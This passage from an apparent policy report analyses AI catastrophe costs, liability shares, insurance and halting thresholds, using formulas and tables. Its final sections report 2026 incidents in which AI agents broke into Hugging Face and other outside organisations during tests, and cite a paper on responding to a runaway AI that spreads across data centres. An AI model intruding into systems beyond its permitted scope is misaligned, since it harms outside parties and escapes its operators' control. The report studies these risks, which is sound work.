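The hurricane comparison probably overstates the damage at its upper end. Maria cost Puerto Rico 87% of a year's output, but much of that was wrecked buildings and roads, which a locked computer system would leave standing. For the blackouts, Stix and colleagues took the value of electricity lost in an outage of 8 to 16 hours and applied it to three months. Companies would buy generators in that time, but hospitals might also run out of supplies, so the error could go either way. (They print the lower end as $0.82 billion at one point, but their own inputs give $0.82 trillion.)

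The ranges can also mislead, because most are just the gap between two chosen figures. That is why extinction appears to have one of the most precise estimates in the table. The work supports a rough conclusion that an AI failure which crippled a large economy would cost trillions of dollars. But it includes no probabilities for the scenarios, so nobody can calculate an expected loss from the table. A plain average of the 12 scenarios would be about $196 trillion, mostly because four end in extinction.

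### Why the worst cases dominate

An operator weighing a precaution needs to know the mean loss, which can be much larger than the typical loss. Suppose 99 of every 100 accidents cost $1 billion each and the other costs $1 trillion. The mean is about $11 billion, and the $1 trillion accident accounts for 91% of it. An operator that plans for the typical accident halts when the probability of an accident reaches 6.25%, while one that plans for the mean halts at 0.57%.

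The first operator won't necessarily correct its estimate through experience. In this example, there is about a 60% chance that none of 50 accidents would cause a trillion-dollar loss. All 50 would then suggest a D of $1 billion.

Losses in practice come in every size, and analysts often describe them with a power law, in which the probability that an accident costs more than x billion dollars is

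P(loss > x) = x^(−α), for x of at least 1.

A smaller α means a heavier tail, with more very large losses. The calculation below caps every loss at $543.5 trillion, the *Playbook*'s figure for extinction, and uses the same halt.

| α | Median loss | Mean loss | Threshold at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $1.6 billion | $3 billion | 2.1% |
| 1 | $2 billion | $14 billion | 0.44% |
| 0.5 | $4 billion | $1.5 trillion | 0.004% |

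The median rises 2.5-fold from the top row to the bottom, but the mean rises nearly 500-fold. People who disagree about α will therefore disagree about when to halt, even if they agree about ordinary accidents.

Some features of AI could make the tail heavy. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could affect a great many businesses at once. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) calculates how this affects an insurer's expected claims. If each of N customers has expected yearly claims of m, ordinary claims total N × m. The risk of a fault in the shared model adds q × N × L, where q is the fault's yearly probability and L is the average loss per customer. With 10,000 customers, ordinary claims of $10,000 each and a 1% chance of a fault that costs every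 customer $1 million, the expected total only doubles, from $100 million to $200 million. But in a year when the fault occurs, the insurer owes over $10 billion.

Knock-on effects can increase a loss further. Trout and colleagues estimate that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of output if it set off an economic slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. They compare this to the months after the 11 September 2001 attacks, when terrorism insurance collapsed, construction froze and airlines stopped flying. D therefore depends partly on how banks, insurers and governments react, which an AI company cannot control or easily predict.

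### Pricing what has never happened

Researchers who expect extreme losses argue that leaving them out of the calculation amounts to setting them at zero. Stix and colleagues think it very likely that society will eventually face a loss-of-control threat. Trout and colleagues say the worst incidents are already becoming more serious, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025, and want insurers to model AI catastrophes now. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so has a commercial interest in the answer.) The trend is real, but it is weak evidence about trillion-dollar disasters, because a lawsuit over a single death involves a far smaller loss.

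Others think such scenarios are too speculative to price. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risks with known odds from uncertainties to which nobody can assign odds, and AI may be worse than either, because nobody can list everything that might go wrong. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sets out this problem at length before proposing a way round it. It also cites Guha and colleagues, who observed in 2023 that machine learning had no agreed standards for measuring catastrophic risk. A practical objection is that anyone can describe a disaster large enough to justify whatever precaution they favour. If extinction is priced at $543.5 trillion, a one-in-a-million guess at its probability gives an expected loss of $543.5 million, almost eleven times the cost of a $50 million halt. The same guess could be used to justify repeated halts.

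*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) avoids the dispute by asking whether AI companies could pay damages of about $20 billion, all or most of which insurers could feasibly cover. That figure is a sensible test of a company's solvency but a poor estimate of D, because it is based on what insurers can pay and hardly at all on the harm AI might do.

Carpenter and colleagues want to combine scenario writing with insurance underwriting. They base their approach on an exercise in which the US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical terrorist attack. In one version, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT scatters radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The insurers are told the wind speed and which neighbourhoods are downwind, and they estimate their losses from property damage, business interruption and workers' compensation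 claims.

For AI, one group would write an equally detailed scenario, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate its probability and cost. The organisers would combine these estimates with what they knew from real accidents, publish the result and start on another scenario. Carpenter and colleagues sketch a scenario in which a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in 20 New York subway cars, exposing 5,000 passengers.

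The method aims to counter what Carpenter and colleagues call the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that the worst event so far is the worst possible. In their model, λ is how often a disaster occurs, ξ is its average cost, and π is the chance that an analyst would have thought of it without the exercise. On average, an analyst who skips the exercise understates the expected loss by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ.

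If a $500 billion disaster happens on average once in 1,000 years and the analyst has a 50% chance of thinking of it, the analyst's estimate of expected annual losses will be too low by an average of $250 million.

Separating the people who write disaster scenarios from the underwriters who estimate their probability also guards against exaggeration. The writers may come to believe their own vivid scenarios, but underwriters who didn't write them can give a frightening one a probability close to zero. Carpenter and colleagues use the term "hyperanxiety" for cases where inflated estimates lead a regulator to block a useful technology.

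The mathematics is a weaker defence than it looks because it assumes that the underwriters' errors in pricing imagined disasters cancel out on average, and there is no real disaster to check their prices against. If the underwriters all err in the same direction, more rounds won't help. Carpenter and colleagues also warn that people who have done the exercise may become overconfident about disasters nobody has imagined.

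Even so, this seems the most useful of the three positions for an operator. It replaces an argument about one enormous number with smaller questions that people can reasonably debate, such as how many passengers were on the train. A detailed story also shows where halting would have broken the chain of events, so it helps estimate both D and the effectiveness of a halt.

### Extinction

There is no agreed finite figure for the loss from human extinction. Posner's estimate of $600 trillion, at $50,000 a life, implies 12 billion lives, more than the number of people now alive. Valuing 8 billion people at $14.2 million each gives about $114,000 trillion, over 200 times the world's total wealth. The statistical-life method doesn't work at this scale because it starts from what people would pay to remove a small risk, and nobody could pay such a sum. Counting the people who would never be born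 raises the total further, with no obvious limit.

A fully liable operator would halt when the probability of catastrophe reached about 1 in 9 million using the *Playbook*'s figure, or about 1 in 1.8 billion using the higher figure. No monitor or expert panel can tell such probabilities apart.

After extinction there would be no victims to sue, no court to hear them and no company to pay, so an operator can expect to pay nothing in damages for it, however large D is. Liability could therefore discourage extinction risks only indirectly, through damages for smaller disasters, as Tan pointed out, and perhaps for near misses. Even then, the damages an operator pays stop growing once the harm exceeds what it can pay, which happens long before extinction.

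### When each party assumes a different loss

Operators, insurers, regulators and courts each need a figure for D, but for different reasons. In the earlier example, an accident costs $1 billion in 99 cases out of 100 and $1 trillion in the other. Suppose staff put the chance of an accident at 1%.

| Who is estimating | Loss assumed | Threshold | Response to a 1% warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator that plans for the typical accident | $1 billion | 6.25% | Carry on |
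| Insurer that pays at most $20 billion | $1.19 billion on average | 5.3% | Carry on |
| Regulator that uses the mean | $11 billion | 0.57% | Halt |
| Court that looks back from the worst case | $1 trillion | 0.006% | Halt |

Even if the insurer understands the risk of extreme losses, its policy limit means it would pay only 2% of a trillion-dollar loss. The premium and any precautions it requires therefore reflect about a ninth of the expected harm. Many insurers have not yet put a figure on AI risk. Trout and colleagues say that most of it is covered "silently", by policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey reported mature governance of autonomous agents. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI losses,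 which removes even this weak pressure on the operator.

Under strict liability, the court measures the harm after it happens, so it doesn't have to predict anything. Over many accidents, the awards average out to the true mean, as long as the company can pay them. The operator, however, still has to predict its liability when it decides whether to halt. If it assumes $1 billion when the mean is $11 billion, it behaves like an operator that bears only a ninth to a twelfth of the harm, and if the risk is growing, it halts about 3.5 doublings of the risk too late. Full liability does not correct a mistake about D, whether honest or self-serving, until a very large accident has happened.

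Under negligence, the court must decide how large a loss the operator should have assumed. If it chooses $1 billion, ignoring a warning of a 1% chance of catastrophe was reasonable, and the operator owes nothing even if the accident cost $1 trillion. If it uses the actual $1 trillion loss, almost any failure to halt looks careless, and the rule comes close to strict liability. An operator that can't predict which figure a court will use has little idea what the law requires of it.

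A regulator could narrow the disagreement by publishing scenarios and values for everyone to use, as the US government does for terrorism insurance. Trout and colleagues want governments and Lloyd's to commission such scenarios for AI. The published losses would surely be wrong in places, but an operator that chose a much lower figure would have to explain why. After an accident, a court could also judge the operator's decision to continue against a figure published beforehand.

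## The share of the harm that operators really bear

An operator can accept a high estimate of D and still carry on, because it expects to pay for only part of the damage. How much it pays depends on whether victims win in court, which of their losses the court counts, and how much money the operator has when they try to collect.

### Splitting the share into parts

Let q be the chance that a court holds the operator liable and h the fraction of the harm that the law compensates. Collectable assets, A, are the most that victims could recover from the operator's own wealth and its liability insurance. If the catastrophe happens, the operator expects to pay

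B = q × min(h × D, A),

where "min" means the smaller of the two amounts. The share borne, s, is B divided by D.

Suppose q is 0.5, h is 0.6 and A is $10 billion. The thresholds below are for the same halt as before, which costs $50 million and removes 80% of the risk.

| Catastrophe size (D) | Expected payment (B) | Share borne (s) | Operator's threshold | Public's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
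| $1 billion | $0.3 billion | 30% | 21% | 6.25% |
| $10 billion | $3 billion | 30% | 2.1% | 0.625% |
| $100 billion | $5 billion | 5% | 1.25% | 0.0625% |
| $1 trillion | $5 billion | 0.5% | 1.25% | 0.00625% |

The operator runs out of money once the harm, D, passes about $17 billion, so its threshold for halting stays at 1.25% for any larger harm. If the risk doubles steadily, the operator halts 4.3 doublings too late for a $100 billion catastrophe and 7.6 doublings too late for a $1 trillion one.

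The effect of a legal reform therefore depends on the size of the accident. Making every kind of loss compensable, so that h rises to 1, would raise the expected payment for a $1 billion accident by two-thirds but would not change it for a $100 billion one. Doubling A would double the expected payment for the larger accident and leave it unchanged for the smaller. Raising q would increase the expected payment for both.

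The ceiling also matters when most accidents are small. In the earlier example, 99 accidents in 100 cost $1 billion and the other costs $1 trillion, for a mean of about $11 billion. An operator certain to be liable for all the harm, but with only $10 billion, would expect to pay 0.99 × $1 billion + 0.01 × $10 billion, or about $1.1 billion. With q at 0.5 and h at 0.6, the expected payment drops to about $350 million and the operator's threshold rises to 18%, compared with 0.57% for the public. Anyone using the formula has to apply the ceiling to each possible loss before averaging, because putting the $11 billion mean into the formula gives $3.3 billion, more than nine times the correct figure.

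### What victims must prove

According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. Victims have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused an injury the law recognises. If they had an independent 80% chance of proving each of these, q, the chance of proving all three, would be about 0.51.

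Proving a breach takes evidence from inside the company and an expert who can explain it. Many of the independent specialists who test frontier models used to work for the big developers. Ramakrishnan points out that they may still own shares in those companies and depend on them for access to models, so victims may struggle to find a witness. But a developer is unlikely to escape liability by claiming that nobody could have predicted what its model did. Ramakrishnan thinks this defence would invite punitive damages, and found no developer that had tried it in a case over dangerous model behaviour. California now bars defendants from blaming the harm on the AI system's autonomy.

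Causation may be harder to prove than breach. If a developer skipped a safety test, the victim must show that the test would have prevented the injury, not just that the model caused it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, argues that many claims will fail on causation because AI models are opaque. Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax the requirement when the defendant was plainly careless. In one case, a ship's captain chose not to search for a sailor last seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the court awarded full damages. Calabresi, by then a judge, later ruled that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. These precedents should help victims of AI accidents, but each concerned a single victim,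 and a judge may be less generous when the claim could bankrupt a large company.

Many AI disasters would involve a criminal who misused the model. Courts sometimes excuse the supplier in such cases. They have ruled, for example, that car dealers need not check whether buyers hold a driving licence. They are stricter with those who keep dangerous things that could be stolen. In 2008 Florida's supreme court recognised a duty to guard anthrax against theft and criminal use. A developer would probably have a similar duty to store a dangerous model securely, but probably not a duty to prevent its model from teaching a future hacker to program.

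A cloud provider is less likely than a developer to be liable for the same disaster. Ramakrishnan sees a compelling case for liability where a provider keeps supplying computing power in reckless disregard of strong evidence that a model is harming people. But he suggests that many companies other than the developer should perhaps be liable only for gross negligence or recklessness. A provider that could have stopped a model but failed to through ordinary carelessness might then owe nothing.

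Operators can lower q themselves by leaving less evidence. A developer that runs a model on its own servers may have logs showing that a criminal used it, but if it publishes the model for anyone to download, victims may never be able to prove which model the criminal had. Operators also have a reason to do less safety testing, because a record of known dangers can help plaintiffs prove their case and seek punitive damages. In the example above, cutting q from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the operator's threshold for a large catastrophe from 1.25% to 2.5%. Negligence law partly offsets this, because a jury may hold a reckless release or a failure to test against the company.

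A negligence rule gives the operator another reason to halt. If halting counts as reasonable care, an operator that halts owes nothing even if the disaster still happens, so halting removes its whole expected payment instead of 80% of it. This lowers its threshold for halting from 1.25% to 1%.

### Losses the law leaves out

Victims who win in court can still recover only part of what they lost. American negligence law covers bodily injury, property damage and the financial losses that follow from them. It usually doesn't cover purely economic loss, meaning lost money without injury to the claimant or damage to their property. In 1927 the Supreme Court held that a dry dock company that had damaged a steamboat's propeller owed nothing to the company that had hired the boat. Negligence law also covers emotional harm only in narrow circumstances.

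This rule could exclude much of the damage from an AI catastrophe from the operator's liability. In the attack described earlier, D was $97 billion, made up of $10 billion in property, $30 billion in lost output and 4,000 deaths valued at $14.2 million each. Most of the lost output might come from businesses that were undamaged but had no electricity. If courts awarded nothing for lost output and an average of $3 million for each death, h would be 23%. If they still awarded nothing for lost output but the full $14.2 million for each death, h would be 69%. Punitive damages could push the total above the actual harm, but the company cannot pay more than A.

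Ramakrishnan calls the worst of these gaps a "remedial black hole". If a carelessly tested AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the developer may owe nothing, because it had no duty to prevent purely economic loss. He wants courts to recognise a duty not to release AI agents that act in ways that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them.

Product liability would help some victims, since it can apply without proof of carelessness. In 2025, a federal trial court in Florida treated a chatbot as a product in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case brought after a teenager's suicide. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle that case and four related ones in January 2026, so no higher court will rule on the point in that case. But American product liability covers only products that a company sells or distributes, so it would not cover a stolen model or one that escaped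 while the developer was using it internally.

### The European rules

The European Union has adopted stricter liability for a narrower group of victims. Its revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even without proof that they were negligent, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It applies to products that reach the EU market or enter service there after that date, so older models mostly stay under the 1985 rules.

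The directive should raise q. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If a case is too technically complex for the victim to prove, the court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, as long as the victim shows that this is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption. It can't exclude its liability by contract, and it doesn't owe less because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage. The new directive also removes countries' option to cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical defective products at €70 million, a limit that would have made liability almost irrelevant to a catastrophe.

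However, only individuals can claim. They can recover for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use solely for work, and loss of data that they don't use for work at all. A hospital couldn't claim for ruined equipment, nor a company for the cost of an intrusion. Free software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt. National laws may also differ on whether a producer escapes liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. That could decide many cases involving AI systems, because even their developers don't fully understand them.

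A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue under national negligence rules by letting courts presume that a company's fault had caused what its AI system did. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses harmed by someone else's AI system therefore still depend on their own country's law.

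### When the money runs out

An operator is judgment-proof if its collectable assets are smaller than the harm it could cause. Shavell's 1986 article showed that such an operator takes too little care under strict liability. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion that might cause $200 billion of damage and must choose between three safety programmes.

| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Developer's total expected cost under strict liability | Society's total expected cost |
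|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Society would want the comprehensive programme, but a strictly liable developer would choose the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a strong incentive to do better, because a careful company can escape liability. The figures only partly support this. If courts demanded the advanced programme, the developer would spend $50 million to comply, since carrying on with the basic one would cost it $60 million in all. If courts demanded the comprehensive programme, complying would cost $200 million, so the developer would choose to be negligent and keep the basic programme, the weakest of the three.

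A company that has already caused a disaster may become more reckless. If it expects a ruinous judgment in two years, it has little left to lose from a second accident but much to gain if a risky project succeeds. Ramakrishnan worries that an AI developer in this position would race even faster to build more powerful systems.

A company's market value is a poor guide to how much it could pay victims after a catastrophe. Most of an AI developer's value comes from profits investors expect it to earn later, and a catastrophe could eliminate those profits. Victims can't recover the shortfall from shareholders, because limited liability means shareholders can lose only what they invested. A parent company normally isn't liable for its subsidiary's debts either, unless the parent was at fault or had abused the legal separation between them.

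### Project companies and indemnities

Data-centre finance uses this separation. A technology company and an investment fund set up a project company, which borrows money, builds the data centre and leases it back to the technology company. Quinn Emanuel's *Client Alert* (2026) reports that technology companies moved more than $120 billion of data-centre spending off their balance sheets this way in about 18 months. Lawyers call such a project company "bankruptcy remote" because its assets and debts stay separate from its parent's.

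The largest deal of this kind paid for Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. The project company, 80% owned by the investment firm Blue Owl and 20% by Meta, raised about $27 billion in loans and $3 billion in equity. If the project company's own carelessness let thieves into the building and led to a catastrophe, victims would be suing a company whose main asset was a data centre pledged to its lenders. Selling the data centre for the full $30 billion would leave $3 billion after the lenders were repaid, and selling it for 10% less would leave nothing.

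These arrangements exist to protect lenders and keep debt off balance sheets, and they don't protect Meta from claims over its own conduct. If Meta carelessly ran a dangerous model in the building, victims could sue it. The structure limits the liability of the building's owners, who usually control only the power, network connections and physical access. Meta has also promised to compensate investors, by up to $28 billion, if the data centre's value falls below an agreed level. This gives Meta a strong financial reason to protect the building, but the promise doesn't cover harm to other people.

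Smaller cloud providers are a greater worry. In 2024 CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, arranged $7.5 billion of debt secured on its chips and customer contracts. If such a provider failed after a disaster, its lenders would be paid out of those assets before victims were. Yet it might be the only company able to shut down a stolen model.

Contracts can also shift liability through indemnities. Cloud agreements commonly include one, under which the customer promises to cover claims that outsiders bring against the provider over the customer's use of the service. Outsiders can still sue the provider, because they never agreed to the contract, but the provider can then recover the money from the customer. If the provider owed $2 billion and the customer could pay only $500 million, the provider would bear the other $1.5 billion. An indemnity from a rich customer can remove nearly all of a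 provider's financial reason to install a better shutdown switch. The customer then has a reason to demand one, if it understands the danger and has the bargaining power.

### What insurance adds

Most of the large figures in data-centre insurance concern the owner's own property. Hindustan Times' *Data centres are straining the insurance market* reports that the biggest packages cover up to $8.5 billion on projects worth up to $25 billion, or about a third of their value. In *Viewpoint*, Delpuech (2026), an analyst at the credit-rating agency S&P Global Ratings, values a single large campus at $20 billion to $30 billion and notes that insurers offer only limited cover for cyber risk. Companies now keep many of the rarest and largest risks themselves.

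None of this insurance is meant to compensate outsiders. A property policy pays the owner to replace burnt chips, and the owner's lenders often have first claim on the payout. In September 2026 Amazon revealed that Iranian drone attacks on some of its data centres in the Gulf had permanently destroyed customers' data. Customers who lose data need a claim against the provider or insurance of their own, even if the owner's buildings are insured.

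Some technology companies have set up "captives", insurance companies that they own. Captives in all industries collected roughly $240 billion in premiums in 2025, according to Hindustan Times. A captive mostly holds its parent's money, so it adds to what victims can collect only if it buys cover from outside insurers or keeps reserves that the parent can't spend.

Cover for harm to other people is patchier. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Fourteen were products or add-ons that expressly cover some AI losses, such as those from a model whose accuracy declines. Six were older types of policy, including cyber and professional liability, that may or may not pay when AI is involved. The other six were existing or expected exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording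 for American insurers, has published an exclusion that removes generative AI from general liability cover.

These counts probably make the cover look better than it is. Leung and colleagues counted a loss as covered if an insurer's public marketing material named it, though the contract itself might not cover it, so they call their result an upper limit. They consider dependence on a few shared models the hardest new problem. An executive at the insurance broker Aon similarly told the Financial Times that insurers might absorb a very large loss at one customer but can't readily price a mistake by a model provider that hits many customers at once. Insurers could feasibly cover about $20 billion, according to the estimate in the last section, but that helps victims only if the operator has bought a policy of that size.

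Insurance also lets victims collect more than the operator itself loses. Suppose $4 billion of the operator's $10 billion in collectable assets is insurance, and the premium doesn't depend on how careful the operator is. After a $100 billion catastrophe, victims would still collect $5 billion on average, but the operator would lose only $3 billion. The probability of catastrophe at which it would halt therefore rises from 1.25% to 2.1%.

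### When customers pay through higher fees

An operator may pass its liability costs on to customers. A model provider can raise its access fees, and a data-centre owner can raise the rent. This doesn't necessarily weaken the operator's incentive to be careful. If competition sets the fee at a level that covers a typical provider's liability costs, a provider that has fewer accidents keeps all the money it saves.

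A provider has less incentive to prevent harm if its fee rises and falls with its own expected liability. Suppose $60 million of safety work would cut a provider's expected damages by $100 million. After the work is done, the provider and its customers renegotiate the fee and split the saving equally, so customers get $50 million through lower fees. The provider has then spent $60 million to gain $50 million. If it expects this, it won't do the work, even though the law makes it pay for all the harm.

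Tsoy studies this kind of bargaining in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety and then negotiates a fee with each business customer. In the main analysis, only the customers bear the harm from accidents, and the provider benefits from safety because it can charge more for a safer AI model. Tsoy reports that making the provider liable leads to a similar result, which makes sense because bargaining divides the same joint gain whoever pays the damages. In either case, the provider can spend too little on safety. It spends more if customers pay a flat subscription than if they pay by the amount of text processed, because usage charges lead customers to use the AI model less, which leaves a smaller gain to share.

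Higher penalties do raise total safety spending in the model, but less than proportionally. Where customers do some of the safety training themselves, the total amount of training data is proportional to

b^(1/(1 + β)),

where b is the cost of accidents to the customers and β measures how fast extra data reduces them. If β is 0.5, doubling b increases the data by 59% and cuts accidents by about 21%. Penalties also lower profits, and Tsoy warns that very strict safety requirements could drive the provider out of the market.

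The model excludes catastrophes, which fees are even less likely to reflect. A provider with $10 billion in assets will never have to pay the other $90 billion of a $100 billion loss, so it has no reason to charge customers for that part.

### Who paid in 2026

The year's break-ins are a small test of this account. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

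The companies that had been broken into had to investigate and repair their systems, and they would bear the cost unless the developers offered to reimburse them or a court ordered the developers to. The companies might not win a lawsuit. The agents were running in the developers' own tests, so American product liability law probably wouldn't apply. Negligence law could, but if an intrusion damages no property, the cost of investigating it may count as purely economic loss, which courts often don't compensate in negligence cases. Ramakrishnan thinks courts would need to create a new duty of care, drawing on the federal law against hacking.

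Both developers paused work without waiting for a judgment. OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, five weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes a halt to its external hacking tests and a pause of several weeks in its riskier training exercises. Neither company has given a cost for its pauses, so this report uses the $50 million assumed earlier for a two-week pause.

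Fear of paying damages for another similar break-in can hardly explain such a pause. If a repeat would do $100 million of harm, an operator with q at 0.5 and h at 0.6 would expect to pay $30 million in damages. That is less than the pause costs, so the operator would carry on even if it were certain of another break-in. But if a repeat would also cost the company $5 billion in lost customers and investment, it should pause once the probability of a repeat reaches about 1.2%. The possibility of a much worse accident would strengthen the case for pausing.

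The developers said they paused for safety. After its second pause, in September, OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. Executives may well have meant this, but they also had commercial and political reasons to stop. Axios reported that, before the second pause, a US senator had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that companies fear a lawsuit's harm to their reputation more than having to pay damages. If so, liability could have influenced the pauses even though the likely damages were small.

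Concern for reputation is less useful against dangers that outsiders don't know about. It didn't make OpenAI's staff stop the agents after the May warning, and the company waited 30 days after discovering the June intrusion to tell the Australian government. An operator that keeps quiet can avoid both lawsuits and lost customers, because a victim can't sue without knowing who entered its systems and customers can't leave over an incident they haven't heard about.

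## Full and partial liability compared

The case for making operators pay for all the harm they cause depends on their controlling the risk, being able to pay, and already bearing every other cost of their decisions. Under these conditions, an operator that weighs its own costs and losses is also weighing the public's. Nobody else needs to know what a precaution costs or how well it works, because courts only have to measure the damage and work out who caused it.

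### Control and the ability to pay

Operators rarely have complete control over the risk, because potential victims can also take precautions. A hospital can keep offline records in case an AI system fails, and a bank can patch its servers. Suppose offline records would cost a hospital $1 million a year and reduce its expected losses by $3 million. If the hospital expected the operator to reimburse it in full, it would have no financial reason to keep them. Courts usually reduce the award when the victim was careless, which gives the hospital a reason to keep the records while the operator still pays for the rest of the loss.

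An operator's limited control over the risk is a weaker objection to full liability than it seems, because the action threshold already accounts for f, the effectiveness of a halt. If a halt would remove only 1% of the risk, the threshold is 80 times as high as if it would remove 80%, so even a fully liable operator won't spend heavily on precautions that barely reduce the risk.

Shared control is a bigger problem. If a developer and its cloud provider could each stop a model, and the law split the damages equally between them, each would halt it only when the probability of catastrophe reached 0.125% in the main example, twice the public's threshold. If the developer had to pay all the damages, the provider would have no reason to stop the model unless a contract gave it one.

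The assumption that operators can pay is false for the largest disasters. Even under full liability, an operator with $10 billion in collectable assets would pay for at most a tenth of the damage from a $100 billion catastrophe, unless the law required companies to set money aside beforehand.

### When a shutdown harms others

Many shutdowns cost other people money too. If a developer withdraws a model that hospitals, banks and shops use, they lose work and sales that the developer doesn't pay for. Let K be the harm that the shutdown does to others. The public then wants a halt only when the probability of catastrophe is above

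(C + K) / (f × D).

An operator that ignores K halts at C / (f × s × D). The two thresholds are equal when

s = C / (C + K).

Suppose a halt costs the operator $50 million and everyone else $200 million, and removes 80% of the risk of a $100 billion catastrophe. The public would want a halt once the probability of catastrophe reaches 0.3125%, but a fully liable operator would halt at 0.0625%, which is too soon. An operator liable for a fifth of the harm would also halt at 0.3125%, because it ignores four-fifths of the cost of the halt and four-fifths of the harm from the catastrophe, and the two errors cancel out.

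Halting at every alarm can be expensive if the monitor is poor. With the 5% false-alarm rate from the earlier example, 10,000 runs produce about 501 alarms, of which 0.9 are real. Halting for all of them would cost the operator $25 billion and avoid $72 billion of expected harm, so a fully liable operator would do it. But if each halt also cost others $200 million, those others would lose $100 billion in total, and the public would be better off if the operator ignored the monitor.

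The harm from a shutdown varies greatly with what the operator or the government shuts down. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* sorts responses to a runaway AI system into three classes. The mildest affect at most one data centre. The next class includes shutting down cloud regions and parts of the network, and the most drastic cuts off power and industrial production. The paper predicts that this last class would disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people, and reserves it for cases where humanity is about to lose control completely. It also predicts a large jump between the first two classes, because a system that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread well beyond two or three.

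The figures for K below are invented, and the other numbers are unchanged.

| Action | Harm to others (K) | Public's threshold | Share that matches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause an internal training run | $0 | 0.0625% | 1 |
| Withdraw a widely used model | $200 million | 0.3125% | 0.2 |
| Shut down a cloud region | $5 billion | 6.3% | 0.01 |
| Cut power to a large area | $100 billion | Over 100% | 0.0005 |

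No single share of liability suits every action. If a court charged operators for only a fifth of the harm to keep them from withdrawing models too readily, they would also spend less on precautions that inconvenience nobody. In the earlier model of yearly spending on care, cutting the share from 1 to 0.2 reduces spending from $78 million to $46 million and raises expected harm from $20 million to $100 million a year.

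The alternative is to keep full liability and make the operator pay for the outage as well. It then compares C + K with the whole of the expected harm, as the public does, and this works for every row of the table. If the operator pays only a fraction t of the outage losses, the matching share is

s = (C + t × K) / (C + K).

An operator that pays for half the outage losses in the main example should therefore bear 0.6 of the harm from a catastrophe. But charging for outages while that share stays low makes things worse. An operator that bears a tenth of the harm halts at a 0.625% risk of catastrophe if it pays nothing for the outage, and at 3.125% if it pays for all of it. Contracts may already have this effect, because customers can demand compensation for downtime.

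Preparation can also reduce K. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* recommends backup power and protected supplies of food and medicine, partly because officials are more likely to order a shutdown if they expect the harm to be manageable. Halving K in the main example lowers the public's threshold from 0.3125% to 0.1875%. The paper warns, though, that restoring service before removing the threat brings back the original danger, so even a well-prepared shutdown can do great harm if the investigation is long.

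Under full liability, the operator described above would halt too soon only if the catastrophe would cost less than $50 billion. With $10 billion in collectable assets, its threshold for halting can't fall below 0.625%, and the public's threshold for withdrawing the model reaches that level when the catastrophe would cost $50 billion. For larger catastrophes, the operator would be too slow to halt.

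A shutdown sometimes benefits other people. If $30 million of the operator's $50 million cost is profit that moves to its competitors, and the shutdown does no other harm, society loses only $20 million. The matching share is then 2.5, so even a fully liable operator waits too long to shut down. This is a reason to award damages above the actual harm, though courts would struggle to work out how much of the operator's lost profit went to its competitors.

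### Benefits that operators cannot charge for

Full liability can also discourage companies from running useful systems. Suppose a model earns its developer $300 million a year and gives other people benefits worth $700 million that the developer can't charge for, such as scientific results that anyone may use. It also carries a 0.5% yearly risk of a $100 billion catastrophe, which is $500 million of expected harm. A developer liable for all of that harm would shut the model down, even though its total benefits exceed its expected harm by $500 million a year. A developer liable for less than 60% of the harm would keep it running.

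A lower share would also make the developer less careful. The government could instead pay the developer a little over $200 million a year for the benefits it provides, which would keep the model running without weakening the developer's incentive to be safe. The general argument would also apply to most products, since most are worth more to their buyers than they cost, yet the law doesn't excuse drug companies or airlines from compensating the people they injure. The argument is stronger for AI if developers go unpaid for unusually large benefits to science, but AI may also do uncompensated harm that never reaches a court.

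The *AI Liability Report* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls for research into combining approaches to liability to protect the public while still encouraging responsible innovation. The calculations above support combining liability with other payments, because a single liability share can't control both how careful developers are and how much AI they run.

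### What negligence can do with a smaller share

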